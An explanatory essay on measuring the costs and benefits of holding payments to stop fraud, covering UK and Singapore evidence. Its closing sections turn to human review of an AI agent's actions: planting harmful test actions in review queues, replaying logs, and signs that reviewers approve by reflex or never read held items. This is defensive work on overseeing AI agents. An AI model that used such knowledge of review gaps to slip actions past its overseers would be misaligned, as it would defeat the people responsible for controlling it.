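Suppose a bank holds 10,000 payments for 9 hours each, and 300 of them are fraudulent. Customers and staff stop 120 of the frauds, worth $2,000 each, and the other 180 go through when the hold ends.

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss prevented | 120 × $2,000 | $240,000 |
| Delay to legitimate payments | 9,700 × 9 hours × $0.50 | −$43,650 |
| Support calls | 1,500 × $8 | −$12,000 |
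| Net saving | | $184,350 |

The $240,000 is right only if all 120 frauds would have succeeded without the hold. Suppose a check at the recipient's bank would have rejected 50 of them. The hold then prevented 70 frauds, and the net saving falls to $84,350. If 30 of those 70 victims later paid the same fraudster through another bank, the net saving falls to $24,350. The hold breaks even if it alone prevents about 28 frauds.

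The bank should also subtract any money it would have recovered after the fraud. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) reports that victims' banks recovered 16 per cent of the value of reimbursable claims in the first year of Britain's reimbursement rule. At that rate, the remaining 40 frauds would have cost $67,200 instead of $80,000, which reduces the net saving to $11,550.

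A nine-hour hold can produce a large net saving and still be the wrong length. Suppose people stopped 110 of the 120 frauds in the first three hours. On the original figures, the last six hours prevented $20,000 of losses and cost honest customers $29,100, so a three-hour hold would have been better. The bank can work this out only if it recorded the time of each cancellation.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

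The 120 stopped frauds are hard to count in practice. When a fraudulent payment goes through, the victim usually reports it eventually, but a customer who cancels a payment loses nothing and may never find out whether it was a fraud.

Honest customers cancel too, because they lose patience or find another way to pay. If customers in the example cancelled 200 payments and 80 were legitimate, a bank that counted every cancellation as stopped fraud would claim to have saved $400,000.

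The same gap can distort the risk score. Take 100 payments of one type, of which 20 are fraudulent. During the hold, customers cancel 16 of the frauds and 14 legitimate payments, and the bank releases the other 70, including four frauds. When the bank retrains its model, it has to decide what to do with the 30 cancelled payments:

- If it labels them all as fraud, the fraud rate for this type appears to be 34 per cent. The new model scores such payments higher, so the bank holds more of them, customers cancel more, and the model seems to have been right.
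- If it leaves them out, the rate appears to be 4 in 70, or about 6 per cent. The new model may then stop flagging these payments because the holds had been working.

The true rate is 20 per cent, and more data of the same kind would not correct either error.

### Ways to fill the gap

The cheapest remedy is to follow up cancelled payments. A month later, the bank can call a random sample of the customers who cancelled and ask whether the seller turned out to be genuine and whether they paid some other way. It can also check whether the recipient's bank has closed the account. Some cases will stay unresolved, so the bank should report the number of frauds stopped as a range. If it follows up 200 cancellations and confirms that 90 were frauds and 60 were legitimate payments, the hold stopped between 90 and 140 frauds in that group.

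A bank can estimate how much fraud a hold stops by comparing payments just below and just above the risk threshold. It doesn't need to know which cancelled payments were fraudulent. Suppose the bank holds payments with a risk score of 1 per cent or more. It takes 20,000 payments that scored just below the threshold and 20,000 that scored at or just above it, then waits six months for reports of fraud. If customers report 200 completed frauds in the lower group and 120 in the upper one, the hold probably stopped about 40 per cent of the fraud in the upper group, since the two groups were almost equally risky before the hold.

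The result applies only to payments near the cut-off. The method works better when the cut-off is a secret score than when it is a published amount, because fraudsters who know the amount can keep their victims' payments below it. The method also counts a fraud as stopped even if the victim then paid through another bank.

To learn how the length of a hold affects fraud, a bank can vary it at random. For example, it could hold half the payments in the nine-hour tier for six hours and the other half for twelve. Any difference in completed fraud between the two groups would then come from the length of the hold or from chance. This test takes many payments. If 1.8 per cent of the payments in one group turn out to be completed frauds, compared with 1.5 per cent in the other, the bank needs about 28,000 payments in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The two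 groups together would contain almost six times as many payments as the worked example.

The bank should be able to defend both hold lengths to a customer, and it should leave urgent and highest-stakes payments out of the trial. The law may also limit such trials. A British bank can't extend a hold at random, because it has to pay as soon as its enquiries show that it should. It could still vary the wording of its warnings or how soon an investigator calls.

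A bank can test a new hold rule by running it silently alongside the old one. The software records which payments the new rule would have held, and the bank later checks which of them customers reported as fraud. This gives a good estimate of false holds before the new rule delays any payments. It can't show whether a victim would have changed her mind during the wait, which is often the whole purpose of a hold.

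### What the British evidence supports

HM Treasury justified Britain's four-day limit with a forecast net benefit of £87.7 million, nearly all of it money that payment firms would no longer have to reimburse. The estimate depends heavily on how many payments would trigger a fraud alert. The Treasury first put this number at 16 to 27 million, then corrected a spreadsheet error and revised it to 2.7 to 16.4 million, or 0.04 to 0.24 per cent of all payments. The correction accounts for most of the drop in the estimated annual benefit to business, from £33.1 million to £9.3 million.

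The assessment compared the new power only with doing nothing, so its forecast is little help in choosing between, say, a two-day and a four-day limit. The independent committee that reviewed the assessment suggested discussing alternatives to the three extra days and rated the plan for monitoring the results as weak.

Frontier Economics, a consultancy, measured actual losses in a study for the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which introduced the reimbursement rule. It collected monthly data from 23 payment firms. After the rule took effect in October 2024, the value of APP fraud on Faster Payments was about 21 per cent lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year.

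UK Finance's totals rose in 2025, but the two sources date frauds differently. UK Finance counts a case when the firm closes the claim, while Frontier Economics used the payment date and included only frauds that victims reported within six months. Victims may take 18 months on average to report investment scams, so many of the 2025 claims probably concern payments made before the rule. Because of this delay, nobody can yet say what has happened to investment scams since the rule took effect.

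It is less certain that the rule caused the fall, because it applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group. The best evidence is that the firms with the most fraud, for which the rule created the largest new costs, improved the most. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut their fraud rate by 52 to 94 per cent, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by 23 per cent at most. But firms with unusually bad figures in one period also tend to improve in the next by chance. The PSR nevertheless said in its announcement that losses had fallen by £73 million "due to the policy", a stronger claim than the evaluation makes.

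The evidence for holds in particular is even weaker. The power to delay payments for longer took effect about three weeks after the reimbursement rule, and the technical report from Frontier Economics lists it as outside the scope of the evaluation. Any effect it had is mixed into the 21 per cent, along with any effects of the warnings, specialist fraud teams and better monitoring of incoming payments that firms were also adding.

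One firm told the evaluators that it had introduced a system to hold and release riskier payments, and that its fraud losses were about half of what it had forecast. It had also brought in new statistical models, clearer warnings and customer education, so the lower-than-forecast losses don't show whether the holds helped.

Some of the fraud may have moved to APP payments abroad, which the rule doesn't cover. Losses on those payments rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase, and frauds that take longer to surface fell as much as the others, its annual net effect is between a cost of £4 million and a benefit of £8 million. That range includes what firms spent on prevention and administration but not the harm of delays to honest customers, which the evaluators lacked the data to estimate. They also found some evidence that fraudsters were asking for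 several smaller payments instead of one large one, so a bank that measures fraud by the number of payments could record an increase even as losses fall.

Reimbursement rates are a poor substitute for these measures because a refund moves the loss to the banks without preventing it. The rates also depend on which claims they include. Frontier Economics found that firms refunded 65 per cent of all confirmed losses, while PSR (2026) reports 88 per cent, excluding claims the firms judged ineligible. PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation on the rules for December 2026, which would be a good time to ask firms how many payments they hold and what happens to those payments.

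### Singapore before and after October 2025

The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that scam losses were 17.9 per cent lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Singapore's hold on rapidly emptied accounts took effect between the two periods, so at first sight it looks like a success.

| | Jan–Jun 2024 | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
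| Scam cases | 26,563 | 19,644 | 16,821 |
| Losses as first published | S$385.6m | S$456.4m | S$410.6m |
| Losses after revision | S$522.4m | S$500.2m | Not yet revised |
| Cases with losses of about S$100,000 or more | About 700 | About 1,000 | About 790 |

The 17.9 per cent fall comes from comparing a new figure for 2026 with a revised one for 2025. *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* (2025), from the government's anti-scam service ScamShield, put losses for early 2025 at S$456.4 million, and the police later raised the figure by almost 10 per cent. A similar revision to the 2026 figure would reduce the fall to about 10 per cent. The revision for early 2024 was much larger because the police reclassified cases, according to The Star's *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$456mil in first half of 2025* (2025). If the 2026 figure were revised by that much, the fall would become a rise.

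Scams were also declining before the rule. The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026) reports the fall for all of 2025, but the rule was in force for only the last 11 weeks of that year. The number of cases is a poor test of the rule because the rule applies to the loss of half an account of at least S$50,000. It would seldom have affected the more than three-quarters of victims in early 2026 who lost less than S$10,000.

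Cases with large losses are a better test, and these had been rising before they fell by 24.5 per cent in early 2026. That reversal is the most encouraging evidence for the rule, but there are several rival explanations:

- DBS had been holding such transfers since June 2025 and added its 12-hour wait for new payees in March 2026, Fintech News Singapore reports. The "before" period therefore includes some holds, and the "after" period includes another measure.
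- From July 2025, police could block the transactions of someone about to pay a scammer. They had issued only two such orders by 21 August, according to Fintech News Singapore, so this power probably explains little. Text messages to potential victims whom banks had flagged were already common, and the authorities credited them with averting S$145 million of losses in the first half of 2025.
- The government ordered Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonation scams, restricted suspects' access to banking and phone services, and introduced caning for scam offences at the end of 2025.

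The breakdown by type of loss doesn't show whether the rule reduced losses either. Money taken from victims' cryptocurrency accounts and wallets fell by S$49.4 million, more than half of the total decline, although the bank rule doesn't cover those transfers. A hold may still have kept some money from reaching a wallet. Losses from fake business emails rose by S$37.8 million, but the rule doesn't cover business accounts. If these two categories barely overlap, the remaining losses fell by about 21 per cent.

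The Singapore Police Force also reports a continuing trend of victims depositing cash into scammers' accounts at cash machines or handing over cash and valuables in person. The rule exempts cash machines, so some fraudsters may be using them to avoid it.

The banks could learn much more from their own records. They could compare accounts holding just over S$50,000 with those holding just under it, before and after October 2025. DBS could also be compared with the banks that started later. No published study appears to make either comparison, or to isolate the effect of a hold's length in any country. The evidence is consistent with holds preventing some losses, but it doesn't show whether a 24-hour hold works better than a 12-hour one.

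### Testing an agent's schedule

An AI agent's operator sees too few serious incidents to test a hold schedule by counting them. But the operator has an advantage over a bank, because a cancelled action often contains the evidence needed to judge it. A colleague can read a cancelled email and see that it had the wrong attachment, while a bank would have to know a stranger's intentions to tell whether a cancelled payment was fraudulent. The operator can have two people grade a random sample of cancelled and released actions without telling them which were cancelled. If the two often disagree, the rules may be unclear.

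The quickest test is to replay old logs. The operator applies a proposed schedule to last month's actions and counts the holds, the hours of delay and the approval requests that would have arrived at night. A replay can also find batches that would exceed a cumulative limit. But the log doesn't show how a reviewer would have responded to a hold or what the agent would have done while waiting, so a replay becomes less reliable after the first hold in a task.

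Operators can test how many harmful actions their reviewers catch by planting test cases, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. The operator adds realistic harmful actions to the queue, and the software blocks them from ever taking effect. Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 40 planted actions within ten minutes. The true catch rate is then probably between 17 and 47 per cent. If the planted actions stay in the queue and reviewers have caught 22 of them after an hour, a one-hour hold would catch nearly twice as many as a ten-minute one. These counts directly estimate the discovery rate for the cost formula.

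Planted cases can make a schedule look more effective than it is, though. They tend to be more obvious than real mistakes, and reviewers who see one every day stay more alert than they would if they only saw real harm twice a year. The operator should tell staff that tests happen but not when, and should repeat the tests whenever the agent's underlying model changes.

Near misses are errors that somebody caught in time or that did little harm, such as a confidential file sent to the wrong colleague instead of to a customer. They are more common than serious incidents and show which tools and instructions cause trouble. They are a poor guide to how often serious harm will occur, because nobody knows how many near misses there are for each serious incident. A rise in reports may also only mean that staff have become better at reporting near misses.

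The operator can also vary hold lengths at random, but only for actions that are easy to undo. It might hold edits to shared documents for either 5 or 20 minutes and compare how many in each group need correcting after release. The result may not apply to emails or payments, which people probably review more carefully.

### Signs that a tier is wrong

Some faults are visible in the records long before anyone has enough data for a proper test:

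- Nobody opens the held items before their release. If no separate model checks them either, the hold is pure delay.
- People approve requests within a second or two. They are probably approving by reflex, and the tier needs fewer requests or a clearer display.
- Cancellations are still arriving steadily when the hold ends, which suggests that it is too short. If they all come in the first tenth of the hold, it is probably too long.
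- Reviewers cancel nearly everything in the tier. A refusal would save them the work, or somebody should correct the instruction that keeps producing these actions.
- Two neighbouring tiers have the same rate of confirmed harm and similar stakes, so the boundary between them serves no purpose.
- Customers switch to another bank for large payments, or staff start sending the agent's emails themselves.

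A tier can work properly and still release everything it holds for years. If it holds 20 actions a month and 1 in 1,000 is harmful, it will catch about one harmful action every four years at best. The tier may still be worth keeping if a single failure would do serious damage, provided planted cases show that somebody is reading what it holds.
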